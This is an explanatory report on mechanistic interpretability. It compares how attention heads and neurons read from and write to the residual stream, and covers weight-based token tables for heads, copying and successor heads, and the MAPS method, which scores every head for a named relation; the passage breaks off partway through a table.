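# Describing attention heads by what they read and write, and how this compares with analysing neurons

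## Attention heads and neurons as parts that read and write

Almost all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network in which attention heads and neurons carry out most of the computation. An attention head carries information from one place in a text to another, while a neuron works at a single place, where it responds to a pattern by contributing a fixed vector. Both take their input from the same running store of information and add their output back to it, so a natural way to describe either one is by the relation between what it reads and what it writes. Researchers can compute much of that relation from the model's weights, the numbers set during training, without running any text through the model. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs, has methods of this kind for both heads and neurons.

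### The residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 entries or more. Its embedding matrix has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The model looks up the row for each token in the text, so it starts with one vector per position. This report uses Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized Meta model, as its running example. Each of that model's vectors has 4,096 numbers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

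The vectors then pass through a stack of paired layers. Each pair has an attention layer, made up of heads, and an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"; many papers say "feed-forward network"), made up of neurons. Each layer computes a new vector for each position and adds it to the one already there. After the last pair, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token.

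Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave this running vector the emphasis it now has. They call it the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Anything a layer writes stays there until some later layer writes its negative. Because the updates are additions and the unembedding is linear, the logits split into one contribution per part, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out in full:

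$$\text{logits} = x^{0} W_U + \sum_{\text{heads}} (\text{head output})\, W_U + \sum_{\text{neurons}} (\text{neuron output})\, W_U$$

Here $x^0$ is the token's embedding and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. Studying a single head or neuron is worthwhile largely because this sum separates its effect on the prediction from the effects of the other parts.

The equation leaves out normalisation. Before each layer reads a vector, and again before the unembedding, the model rescales the vector to a standard size, by a factor that depends on the whole vector. The split into contributions is therefore exact only if that factor is held fixed. Ferrando and colleagues note that the remaining weights of the normalisation step fold into the next matrix, and most papers then omit the step from their formulas, as the formulas below do.

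### What a neuron reads and writes

A neuron holds a reading vector $w_{in}$ and a writing vector $w_{out}$, each as long as the residual stream vector $x$. Its output is

$$f(x \cdot w_{in})\; w_{out}$$

The dot product measures how far $x$ points in the direction of $w_{in}$. The function $f$ is nonlinear; the simplest choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. The output of $f$ is a single number, the neuron's activation. The neuron multiplies $w_{out}$ by this number and adds the result to the stream at the same position. It reads nothing from other positions, and its contribution lies along the same line for every text.

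Llama 3.1 and many other recent models use gated neurons. Each gated neuron has two reading vectors, $w_{gate}$ and $w_{in}$, and its activation is $\text{Swish}(x \cdot w_{gate})\,(x \cdot w_{in})$, where Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. Since the second factor can be negative, a gated neuron can subtract its writing vector as well as add it. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) use this property in their analysis in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*.

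Ferrando and colleagues give the standard reason for treating individual neurons, rather than mixtures of them, as units. If an MLP layer were just two matrices in a row, one could rotate the space between them, undo the rotation in the second matrix, and get the same outputs from a completely different set of "neurons". The function $f$ prevents this because it acts on each activation separately. The division into neurons is therefore part of the network's own structure, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that each neuron means something on its own.

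### What a head reads and writes

A head's output at position $i$ is a weighted sum over that position and all earlier ones:

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\; x_j W_V W_O$$

The weights $a_{ij}$ are the attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$. They are positive and sum to one. The value matrix $W_V$ compresses the vector at position $j$ to the head's own small dimension, which is 128 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, and the output matrix $W_O$ expands the result back to full length. The attention weights come from a second computation, with a query matrix $W_Q$ and a key matrix $W_K$:

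$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left( \frac{x_i\, W_Q W_K^{\top}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{head}}} \right)$$

where $d_{head}$ is the head's dimension. (The formula ignores token order, which most current models bring in by rotating the queries and keys.)

Elhage and colleagues saw that the four matrices only ever act in pairs. The product $W_Q W_K^{\top}$, the QK matrix, determines where the head attends. The product $W_V W_O$, the OV matrix, determines what the head writes about a position it attends to. Some papers call the OV matrix VO, and papers that use column vectors write the factors in the opposite order, but these differences are only notational. Textbooks stack the results of all heads in a layer and multiply the stack by one large output matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head turns the multiplication into a sum over heads, which shows that the heads in a layer work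 independently and each adds its own output to the stream.

To show that a head's two halves can be treated separately, Elhage and colleagues propose running a model twice. The first run records every attention weight, and the second reuses those weights instead of computing new ones. In a model with only attention layers, the logits in the second run are then a linear function of the input tokens. Normalisation aside, a head is non-linear only in how it determines where to attend.

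The separation causes errors that are visible in small models. Suppose a head helps a one-layer model to complete "keep … in" with "mind" and "keep … at" with "bay". The QK matrix links "keep" to the later words "in" and "at", and the OV matrix links "keep" to "mind" and "bay". Neither matrix represents all three words together, so the same head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights of their one-layer models.

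The QK matrix of an attention head selects positions. The OV matrix determines, through $W_V$, which part of the vector at a position the head picks up, and also what the head writes. Researchers commonly call the QK matrix the reading half of a head and the OV matrix the writing half. The survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this description, as do Ferrando and colleagues. The labels are convenient but a bit loose, because the OV matrix also does part of the reading. It is already a complete map from an input vector to an output vector, which is why most weight-based work on heads starts there.

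Written this way, a head is more like a neuron than it first appears. In Llama 3.1 8B, multiplying out a head's $W_V W_O$ gives a sum of 128 terms, each of which pairs one column of $W_V$ with one row of $W_O$. Each term takes a dot product with a reading vector and multiplies a writing vector by the result, as a neuron does but without the function $f$. The head is in effect 128 linear neurons that share one attention pattern and read from other positions. But there is no non-linearity between $W_V$ and $W_O$, so the rotation argument for treating neurons as units does not hold for these terms. Infinitely many other sets of 128 pairs give the same OV matrix, and no set is the true one. The analyst therefore has to choose the reading and writing directions inside a head, whereas a neuron's are already given.

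Attention heads and neurons also differ greatly in number and size. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists 32 layers for the 8B model, each with 32 heads and 14,336 neurons. The other figures in the table follow by arithmetic.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Attention heads | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Per layer | 32 | 14,336 |
| Whole model | 1,024 | 458,752 |
| Directions one unit can write in | up to 128 | 1 |
| Weights one unit uses | about 2.1 million | 12,288 |

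The model has 448 neurons for every head, and each head uses about 170 times as many weights as a neuron. Groups of four heads share their key and value matrices, which make up half of each head's weights. This is called grouped-query attention. Counting shared weights once, the neurons hold about 5.6 billion of the model's 8 billion weights and the heads about 1.3 billion. The largest model in the family, with 405 billion weights, has 16,128 heads and 6.7 million neurons. Someone could conceivably look through descriptions of all those heads by hand, but not of all those neurons.

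### Describing a unit by the texts that activate it

Researchers usually find out what a unit does by activation-based analysis, which means running text through the model and recording how the unit responds. For a neuron, they collect the passages on which its activation is highest and look for what those passages have in common. For a head, they plot its attention pattern, meaning the weights $a_{ij}$ on some text, or inspect the vectors it writes. This method has the considerable advantage of showing what the model does on real inputs, and for some units it gives clear answers.

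*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a 2023 experiment in which the language model GPT-4 wrote short explanations of the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, from records of their activations. One explanation was that a neuron "activates for military related words". For more than 1,000 neurons, the explanation correlated with the neuron's real behaviour at 0.8 or better, but for the vast majority it did not capture the behaviour.

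In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) argue for analysing heads from their weights and name three drawbacks of running the model on sample text instead. The first is that a head can behave differently on different inputs, so the results miss any function that the sample doesn't call for. For example, a head that links countries to their capitals might appear inactive on a corpus of computer code.

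The second drawback is that a full account of a head could require running the model over its whole training corpus, which takes a lot of compute and is impossible if the corpus is not public. Researchers therefore use samples. Gerstner and Schütze, who use activations to support their weight analysis, searched 20 million tokens, a tiny part of what a modern model trains on, for the strongest activations of the neurons they examined closely.

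Third, the top examples can mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked up the sentences that most strongly activated a given unit of BERT, an early Google language model, in each of four datasets. For unit 221, the top questions from the website Quora suggested a pattern about the meaning of song titles. Sentences from a Wikipedia-based dataset suggested historical events, or perhaps sentences that open with a date. Sentences from novels showed people pulling documents and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. Each list on its own would have convinced most readers. Across 25 randomly chosen units, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit over the four datasets.

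More worryingly, annotators found patterns about as often in the control condition. They agreed on a pattern in 80% of the lists for real units and 82% of the lists for random directions in the same space, but in only 14% of the lists of randomly drawn sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute these results partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to resemble one another. They add that each dataset occupies its own region, so the furthest-out sentences differ from one dataset to the next. A shared theme among a unit's top examples is thus weak evidence that the unit stands for that theme.

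The result does not apply directly to neurons as defined above. Bolukbasi and colleagues use "neuron" for a single coordinate of BERT's final output vector. No function $f$ singles those coordinates out, so it is not very surprising that they did no better than random directions. MLP neurons might do better on the same test. Still, *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports the same general problem for learned features, which are directions that a separate network is trained to extract from a model in the hope that each has one meaning. Some of these features activate in several kinds of context, and a feature's description depends largely on which kind supplies the top examples.

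Attention patterns show where a head attends but not what information it moves. Ferrando and colleagues point out that attention weights also don't reflect the size of the vectors they multiply, so a head can attend heavily to a position and move almost nothing from it.

### Units with several jobs

Part of the difficulty comes from the neurons and heads themselves and would remain even with a perfect sample. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, call a neuron or head polysemantic if it represents several unrelated concepts or performs different functions depending on the input. They examined the ten learned features most closely tied to each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic. They used their own judgement to decide what counted as "unrelated". Another reader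 might judge differently, but would need a very different standard to find that only a minority of heads are polysemantic.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) defines this as a network representing more features than it has neurons, by giving the features directions that are nearly but not exactly at right angles. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more that are close to it. Each feature is then spread over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many features. The residual stream is under similar pressure because all the neurons communicate through it, and Llama 3.1 8B has 112 neurons for every dimension of the stream.

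People sometimes use "polysemanticity" and "superposition" as if they meant the same thing, which causes confusion about heads. Polysemanticity describes how a unit behaves. Superposition can explain that behaviour, but it is a claim about how the network stores features. A neuron has one writing direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, it writes the same vector for both, and other parts of the model have to work out which one was present. A head has up to 128 writing directions, so it could link countries to capitals along some of them and verbs to past tenses along others without interference. A polysemantic head is therefore not in itself evidence of superposition.

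### Input-output functionality

Gerstner and Schütze use the term input-output functionality for the relation between what a unit reads and what it writes. They contrast it with two older ways of describing neurons, by the contexts that activate them and by their output vectors alone. For example, a neuron's reading vector might detect that the word "review" is a likely next token. The neuron strengthens that prediction if its writing vector points the same way, and weakens it if the writing vector points the opposite way. A list of the neuron's top texts might look the same in both cases. The angle between the two vectors distinguishes them, and computing it takes one line of arithmetic per neuron.

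The same paper also compares heads with neurons. In their account of related work, Gerstner and Schütze describe Elhelo and Geva as investigating the input-output functionality of heads "instead of neurons". The description is fair, but the two papers measure somewhat different things. Gerstner and Schütze compare directions inside the residual stream, without using the vocabulary. Elhelo and Geva translate both ends of the OV matrix into tokens and ask which output tokens a head promotes for a given input token. Their method, MAPS, scores every head in a model this way. They leave the QK matrix aside, so their result describes what a head writes if it attends to a token, but not whether it ever attends to that token. A neuron's reading vectors cover both questions, because they determine when it activates and how strongly.

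"Input-output" can also describe a measurement, in which one runs a prompt, records what the head adds to the residual stream, and compares that with what it read. From here on, the term mainly has its weight-based sense, and measurements serve mostly as a check on it. Elhelo and Geva ran such a check with prompts like "This is a document about England" and found that the weight-based and measured results agree well for most of the operations they tested, but less well for some.

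A description of the head based on token embeddings can differ from what the head does on a real prompt for two obvious reasons. The head spreads its attention over several positions, so its output mixes what it would write about each of them. Also, the vector it reads in layer 20 is no longer the embedding of the token at that position, because 19 layers have added to it. The OV matrix is exact for any input vector, but to describe the head in words, the analyst has to choose which vectors to use, and token embeddings are a substitute for the ones the head reads in practice.

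## A head's weights as a table from input tokens to output tokens

An analyst can describe an OV matrix in words by using the model's embedding matrix to supply input vectors and its unembedding matrix to name the output vectors. Multiplying the OV matrix by the embedding matrix on one side and the unembedding matrix on the other gives a table with a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary. The entry in row "France" and column "Paris" scores how strongly the head promotes "Paris" when it reads "France".

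### Deriving and reading the table

Let $E$ be the embedding matrix, $W_{OV}$ the product $W_V W_O$, and $U$ the unembedding matrix (written $W_U$ in the logit equation above). Suppose a head gives all its attention to one position, which holds token $s$, and suppose the vector there is still the token's embedding. The calculation then has three steps:

$$1_s \;\longrightarrow\; 1_s E \;\longrightarrow\; 1_s E\, W_{OV} \;\longrightarrow\; 1_s E\, W_{OV}\, U$$

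Here $1_s$ is a row of zeros with a single 1 in the place of token $s$. Multiplying it by $E$ picks out the embedding of $s$. The OV matrix turns that embedding into the vector that the head adds to the residual stream. Because logits are sums of contributions, multiplying this vector by $U$ gives the head's direct contribution to the score of each token. Doing the same for all tokens at once stacks the rows into

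$$M = E\, W_{OV}\, U$$

If the head spreads its attention over several positions, its contribution is the weighted average of the corresponding rows.

Elhage and colleagues derived this product for small attention-only models. They expanded the model into a sum with one term for each path from the input tokens to the logits. In a one-layer model, one path runs straight from embedding to unembedding and one runs through each head, and $M$ describes what a head's path does to tokens. Normalisation aside, the table is exact there, because no other layer comes between the head and the tokens on either side. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, applied the same product to trained models with many layers and with MLPs, mainly GPT-2. In such models the table is an approximation, and its accuracy depends on the head.

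Elhage and colleagues estimate that the full table has about 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. For Llama 3.1, with roughly 130,000 tokens, it has about 17 billion. The table is the product of two factors, $E W_V$ and $W_O U$, which together hold only about 33 million numbers for Llama 3.1 because each head has 128 dimensions. An analyst can therefore store the factors instead of the table and compute individual rows when needed.

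Each row lists how the head changes every token's score when it attends to a given token. In their one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found that a head attending to "Israel" can raise the score of "nes", which is part of "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament, because the tokeniser splits that word after the K. Each column lists the tokens that lead the head to promote a given token. The diagonal contains each token's effect on its own score, and a negative entry means the head lowers the score.

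Entries in the same row are safe to compare. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so adding 5 to every entry in a row would change no prediction, and an entry of 2 means little without the rest of its row. Comparing entries down a column is riskier, because each row can have its own baseline and scale.

### A head with six tokens

Take a vocabulary of six tokens: France, Egypt, Japan, Paris, Cairo and Tokyo. Give each a one-hot embedding, meaning a vector with a 1 in the token's own place and zeros elsewhere, and let the unembedding read off the same six places. Then $E$ and $U$ are both identity matrices and $M$ equals $W_V W_O$. A head of dimension 3 that maps each country to its capital, with strengths 3, 2 and 1, has these weights:

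$$W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\ 0&1&0\\ 0&0&1\\ 0&0&0\\ 0&0&0\\ 0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&3&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0&2&0\\ 0&0&0&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The value matrix reads the three countries into three separate slots and ignores the capitals. The output matrix writes a capital for each slot. Their product is the table:

| Token read | France | Egypt | Japan | Paris | Cairo | Tokyo |
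|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Egypt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Japan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Paris | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cairo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tokyo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If this head were the only contributor to the logits and attended fully to "France", the softmax would give "Paris" a probability of about 80%. If it attended fully to "Japan", "Tokyo" would get about 35%. With attention split evenly between "France" and "Egypt", the head adds 1.5 to the logit for "Paris" and 1 to the logit for "Cairo". When it attends to a capital, it writes nothing.

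### Copying, and a test for it

A copying head raises the score of whatever token it attends to. If the head above wrote each country back to itself, its table would have 3, 2 and 1 in the first three places of the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. It could not also copy the capitals independently, because the table of a head of dimension 3 has at most three independent rows. Real heads can copy more tokens than they have dimensions because real embeddings overlap. In the table of a 128-dimensional head, the diagonal entry can be the largest in thousands of rows, but the head then also promotes tokens with similar embeddings. This fits the one-layer models of Elhage and colleagues, where most heads used much of their capacity to copy the attended token and, less strongly, tokens like it.

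They wanted a single statistic that would pick out copying heads automatically, and settled on eigenvalues. A row $v$ of token weights is an eigenvector of $M$, with eigenvalue $\lambda$, if

$$v M = \lambda v$$

When $\lambda$ is positive, a head that reads this mixture of tokens raises the scores of the same mixture. The mixture usually has both positive and negative weights. A typical one would give singular words positive weights and plural words negative weights, so that words in each group raise the scores of their own group and lower those of the other. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many that are complex numbers. In a trained one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues judged 10 of the 12 heads to be significantly copying on this measure, and they got the same impression from reading through the tables by hand.

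The diagonal copying head passes easily, with eigenvalues 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0. For the country head, every eigenvalue is zero. Applying its table twice gives nothing, since countries go to capitals and capitals go to zero, so $M^2 = 0$. Any eigenvector then has to satisfy $\lambda^2 v = v M^2 = 0$, which forces $\lambda = 0$. A head whose weights were all zero would produce the same result. The test therefore gives no information about the country head, and the same is true of any head that maps one set of tokens to an entirely different set. (Singular value decomposition, a different way of splitting up a matrix, returns 3, 2 and 1 for both heads.)

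If the head had dimension 6 and also mapped each capital back to its country at the same strengths, its eigenvalues would be 3, 2, 1, −1, −2 and −3. Half are positive and half are negative, as one would expect from an untrained head, even though this head maps tokens systematically.

The products $AB$ and $BA$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so the huge table has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the small matrix $W_O U E W_V$, which is 128 by 128 in Llama 3.1 8B. This small matrix measures how much of its own output the head would read. For the copying head, it has 3, 2 and 1 on its diagonal. For the country head, it is all zeros, because the head writes capitals and reads only countries.

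Elhage and colleagues warn that positive eigenvalues don't prove copying either, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues while some tokens lower their own score. For instance, a two-token table with rows (−1, 2) and (−3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but its first token lowers its own score and raises the other's. They also tried other measures, such as how often a token raises its own score more than any other's. All the measures agreed for the heads they studied, but they did not regard any of them as a full definition. The eigenvalues sum to the same number as the diagonal entries, which helps explain the agreement. Some heads in somewhat larger models carry over a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. This further complicates the definition, because it is copying in a sense, though no single token gets copied.

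### Heads that researchers have read this way

Dar and colleagues computed the table for all 384 heads of GPT-2 medium and printed the 50 highest-scoring token pairs for a few of them. Some heads linked parts of words, and others dealt with gender, geography, spelling, parts of speech or topics. The pairs show that the tables of larger models can be legible, but not how often, because Dar and colleagues chose the heads by hand.

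*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) then used the table to check a specific claim about a head. The paper studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gives the right name, here "Mary", a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues replaced one head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how much the gap between the right and wrong names' logits changed. Replacing heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer, then the head, both counted from zero) sharply reduced the gap. These heads attend mostly to the correct name, with an average weight of 0.59, and the more they attend to a name, the more they write in its direction. The paper calls them name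 movers.

That evidence comes from activations on one kind of sentence, so Wang and colleagues used the weights to check whether the heads copy names in general. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, and applied the final normalisation and the unembedding. They then counted how often the name was among the top five tokens in the vocabulary. Across 1,000 samples, this happened more than 95% of the time for each of the three name movers and less than 20% of the time for the average head. The calculation assumes that the head attends fully to the name, so it tests only what the head writes.

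Replacing heads 10.7 and 11.10 had the opposite effect, increasing the correct name's lead. These heads also attend to names, but they lower the scores of the names they attend to. With the sign of the OV matrix reversed, they scored 98% on the same test, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they make the model's predictions less confident, since a confident wrong prediction incurs a high loss in training. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) focuses on head 10.7, which it calls L10H7. Copy suppression means lowering the score of a token found earlier in the text, where a copying head would raise it. It appears in the table as a negative diagonal.

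*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that head 19.1 of GPT-2 medium, a larger model, also lowers the logits of whatever tokens it attends to. The negative heads in GPT-2 small attend to all the names, but this one may single out the name that the model should avoid. It would then help the model choose the right name, not just make it less confident. The two kinds of head could have much the same table, because they differ in where they attend.

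Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, studied a relation off the diagonal. A successor head reads "Monday" and promotes "Tuesday", or reads "2" and promotes "3". They tested the numerals from 1 to 200, number words up to "twenty", "first" to "tenth", letters, and the full and abbreviated names of days and months. They passed each token's embedding through the model's first MLP layer, then through the head and the unembedding. They counted a token as a success if its successor scored higher than every other token in the same sequence, and called a head a successor head if it succeeded on more than half of the tokens. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion weights.

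This test is more lenient than the one for name movers. "Tuesday" has to score higher than only the six other days, while a name has to rank in the top five of some 50,000 tokens. Numerals make up about two thirds of the list, before counting spelling variants, so a head could in principle qualify on numerals alone. However, Gould and colleagues studied one head in Pythia-1.4B much more closely, and their findings make it hard to dismiss the result as an artefact of the scoring.

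They extracted learned features from the vectors this head reads. On average, 58.5% of the numbers ending in a given digit had the same most important feature. Passing the feature for "ends in 2" through the OV matrix and the unembedding raised the scores of numbers ending in 3. A linear classifier trained only on numerals recovered the right last digit for 94 of 102 tokens from the other sequences, such as months and number words. The head can therefore move "ends in 2" to "ends in 3" for many sequences at once, without a separate entry for each pair of neighbours. This is how a map with few dimensions can fill in so many cells of the table correctly.

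The account has a gap. Gould and colleagues also split each vector into one part for its place in the sequence and another for which sequence it belongs to. Recombining parts from different tokens gave vectors that decoded to the right token every time on held-out pairs. But the head did not always produce the successor when run on these vectors, so it may read something that the split misses.

### Heads that would reproduce their own output

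One can also look for regularities in the OV matrix without bringing in the vocabulary. Feng and Li (2026), in *Scaled Idempotence in Transformer Attention*, ask what would happen if a head read its own output. A matrix is idempotent if applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. It is scaled idempotent if the second application only multiplies the result by some number $\alpha$. With $T$ for the OV matrix, the condition is $T^2 = \alpha T$, and Feng and Li measure how nearly a head satisfies it by

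$$P(T) = \frac{\langle T^2, T\rangle^2}{\lVert T^2\rVert^2\, \lVert T\rVert^2}$$

This is the squared cosine between $T^2$ and $T$, each treated as one long list of numbers. It ranges from 0 to 1 and doesn't depend on the sign of $\alpha$. The six-token copying head scores 0.94. The country head has no score, since its $T^2$ is zero.

Feng and Li computed the score for all 15,936 heads in six models with 2.8 billion to 235 billion weights. Between 4% and 8% of each model's heads scored at least 0.9. As a control, they paired each head's output matrix with the value matrix of another head in the same layer. None of these mismatched heads reached 0.9, and their median score was about 0.0001. They also tested 7,304 heads from nine models by scrambling which reading directions pair with which writing directions, while preserving each head's singular values, its reading and writing subspaces,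 and the angles between them. The median score fell from 0.336 to about 0.0001. Low dimension and overlapping subspaces therefore can't explain the pattern, and training must have arranged the pairing. In every layer, a computer search found rearrangements of sampled heads that scored above 0.8, so most heads could have the property but don't.

A high score doesn't make a head a copying head, for two reasons. In the three largest models, 69% to 76% of the high-scoring heads have a negative $\alpha$, so they would reverse their own output. Elhage and colleagues suggested that heads with large negative eigenvalues may clear old information out of the residual stream, but Feng and Li don't test whether these heads do so. The condition also allows a head to write something quite different from what it reads. For example, a six-token head that reads only "France" and writes 3 towards "Paris" and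 0.1 towards "France" satisfies the condition exactly, with $\alpha = 0.1$, but anyone reading its table would call it a country-to-capital head.

The property's function in the model is unknown. A head never reads its own output during a single run, because it reads the stream before adding to it. Feng and Li nonetheless applied OV matrices to real head outputs from four models. High-scoring heads largely preserved the outputs' direction, with median squared cosines of 0.84 to 0.89, compared with about 0.01 for low-scoring heads. This shows that the property isn't limited to directions the model never uses, but, as Feng and Li acknowledge, it doesn't show that the model's predictions depend on the property.

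### Choices behind the table

The studies above don't all compute exactly the same table. Elhelo and Geva's method, which scores every head in a model, uses another combination of choices about how to compute it.

| Study | Vector fed to the head | Normalisation before unembedding | What the study looks at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | Embedding | Left out | Largest entries, eigenvalues |
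| Dar and colleagues | Embedding | Left out | Highest-scoring pairs in the table |
| Wang and colleagues | Residual stream after the first MLP | Applied | Name in the top five of its row |
| Gould and colleagues | Embedding passed through the first MLP | Left out | Successor ahead of the rest of its sequence |
| Elhelo and Geva | Embedding | Left out | Target among the top entries of its row |

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so there is no choice about which to use on the input side. When a model has two separate matrices, Elhelo and Geva follow Elhage and colleagues in using the embedding for input and the unembedding for output, as the more faithful choice. An embedding represents the token that is present, while an unembedding vector represents a token that the model predicts. Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying $E$ by $U$ directly gives something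 like a table of which token follows which, with "Obama" after "Barack". A head in a late layer may well read the prediction formed at a position rather than the token there, in which case rows built from embeddings describe inputs the head rarely gets.

Dar and colleagues arrive at the table by another route, which exposes a further choice. They express an arbitrary residual stream vector $x$ as scores over the vocabulary, $xU$, and then need a matrix $U'$ that undoes this step, so that $U U'$ is the identity. The head's effect on the scores is then exactly

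$$x\, W_{OV}\, U = (xU)\,(U'\, W_{OV}\, U)$$

Mathematically, the natural choice for $U'$ is the pseudo-inverse, but it works badly in practice. People read only the top few dozen tokens of a list, and with the pseudo-inverse those tokens don't represent the whole vector well. Dar and colleagues therefore use the transpose of $U$, which in GPT-2 is $E$, and give up exactness for a readable list. The transpose and the inverse are the same matrix in the six-token example, which is one of several ways that example is simpler than a real model.

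Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did well on the names task after they removed any one MLP layer except the first. Later heads evidently rely on what the first MLP adds, which is a good reason to include it in the table. The two studies that include it do so differently. Gould and colleagues feed the bare embedding to the MLP and keep only its output, so each token has one fixed vector. Wang and colleagues use the actual residual stream, which also contains the embedding and whatever the first attention layer brought in from other words. Their version is closer to what the head reads, but it requires running the model on some text.

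Layer normalisation changes a vector's direction as well as its length, because it subtracts the average and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Dar and colleagues leave normalisation out on the grounds that it changes only the length, which is true only of its division step. Elhage and colleagues fold the other two steps into the neighbouring matrices, so only the division, by one positive number per vector, remains. That division can't change the order of entries within a row, so top-ten lists stay the same.

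Comparisons between rows are unreliable because each row scales with the length of its input token's embedding. If the embedding of "France" were twice as long, its row would double and the entry for "Paris" would rise from 3 to 6, even though normalisation removes the extra length before a first-layer head reads the embedding. Elhelo and Geva point out that the highest entries in the whole table therefore favour tokens with long embeddings, and may even come from a single row. This objection applies to the lists of top pairs that Dar and colleagues printed, but tests that rank tokens within a row largely avoid it.

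**Biases.** Some models, including GPT-2, add constant vectors (biases) at various steps, and the formula for $M$ ignores them. A bias added to a head's values is fairly harmless because attention weights sum to one, so it adds the same vector to the head's output whatever the head reads. This shifts every row of the table identically, which can change which tokens score highest in a row but can't make the head treat "France" and "Japan" differently. Elhelo and Geva omit biases from $M$ but include the value bias when they measure real outputs, so their two measurements could differ slightly for this reason alone.

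None of these adjustments helps with a head that writes for other parts of the model to read, because the table covers only the direct path from the head to the logits. In the names task, Wang and colleagues also identified heads that detect a repeated name and heads that use this signal to shift the name movers' attention away from it. These heads mainly affect where other heads attend, and there is no reason to expect a list of vocabulary tokens to describe that effect. Elhage and colleagues found that, in wide models, embeddings and unembeddings mostly occupy a small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions. A head could read and write only in the remaining dimensions and have a table that looks like noise.

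Dar and colleagues offer some evidence that vocabulary tokens are still a reasonable way to describe much of GPT-2 medium. They ran the model on 60 film reviews and checked whether the top tokens of each layer's most active weight vectors were also among the top 100 tokens of the residual stream after that layer. These tokens overlapped more often than they did with a randomly chosen residual stream vector, though Dar and colleagues claim a match only "at least to some extent". Elhelo and Geva find heads with recognisable token relations mostly in the middle and upper layers. An unreadable table is weak evidence that a head in the lower layers does nothing of interest.

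## Scoring every head for an operation named in advance

The studies of name movers and successor heads each looked for a single operation. Elhelo and Geva generalised that kind of test. Their method, MAPS ("Mapping Attention head ParameterS"), scores every head in a model for any operation that an analyst can write down as word pairs, such as country to capital. Because the operation is named first, the analyst knows which rows of a head's token table to look at. The analyst could not search every possible set of rows, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has $2^{50{,}000}$ of them.

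### From word pairs to a score

Elhelo and Geva collected pairs for 20 relations in four categories. The algorithmic relations include copying a word, mapping it to its first letter and mapping a year to the next one. The knowledge relations include country to capital and product to company. The linguistic relations include verb to past tense and word to antonym. The translation relations map English words to French or Spanish. The pairs came from Wikidata, word lists, published datasets and ChatGPT, and they checked ChatGPT's examples by hand.

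They then discarded every pair in which either word takes more than one token, because the table has rows and columns only for single tokens. The remaining pairs depend on the model's tokeniser. Country to capital has 45 pairs for Llama 3.1, 43 for GPT-2 and for Phi-2 (a small Microsoft model), and 32 for the Pythia models. They also dropped any relation left with 30 pairs or fewer. As a result, only the Llama models have scores for translation, but they have none for "year to following" because their tokeniser splits four-digit years.

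For each head, they compute the table $M = E\,W_{OV}\,U$ described in the previous section, or at least the rows they need. The relation score is

$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbb{1}\left[\,t \in \text{top}_k(m_s)\,\right]$$

Here $D_R$ is the list of pairs for relation $R$, and $m_s$ is the row of $M$ for the source token $s$. The bracket equals 1 if the entry for the target token $t$ is among the $k$ highest in that row, and 0 otherwise. The score is therefore the share of pairs for which the head, when it reads the source token, promotes the target token more than nearly every other token in the vocabulary.

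The value of $k$ differs by model and relation:

| Models | Copying and name copying | All other relations |
|---|---|---|
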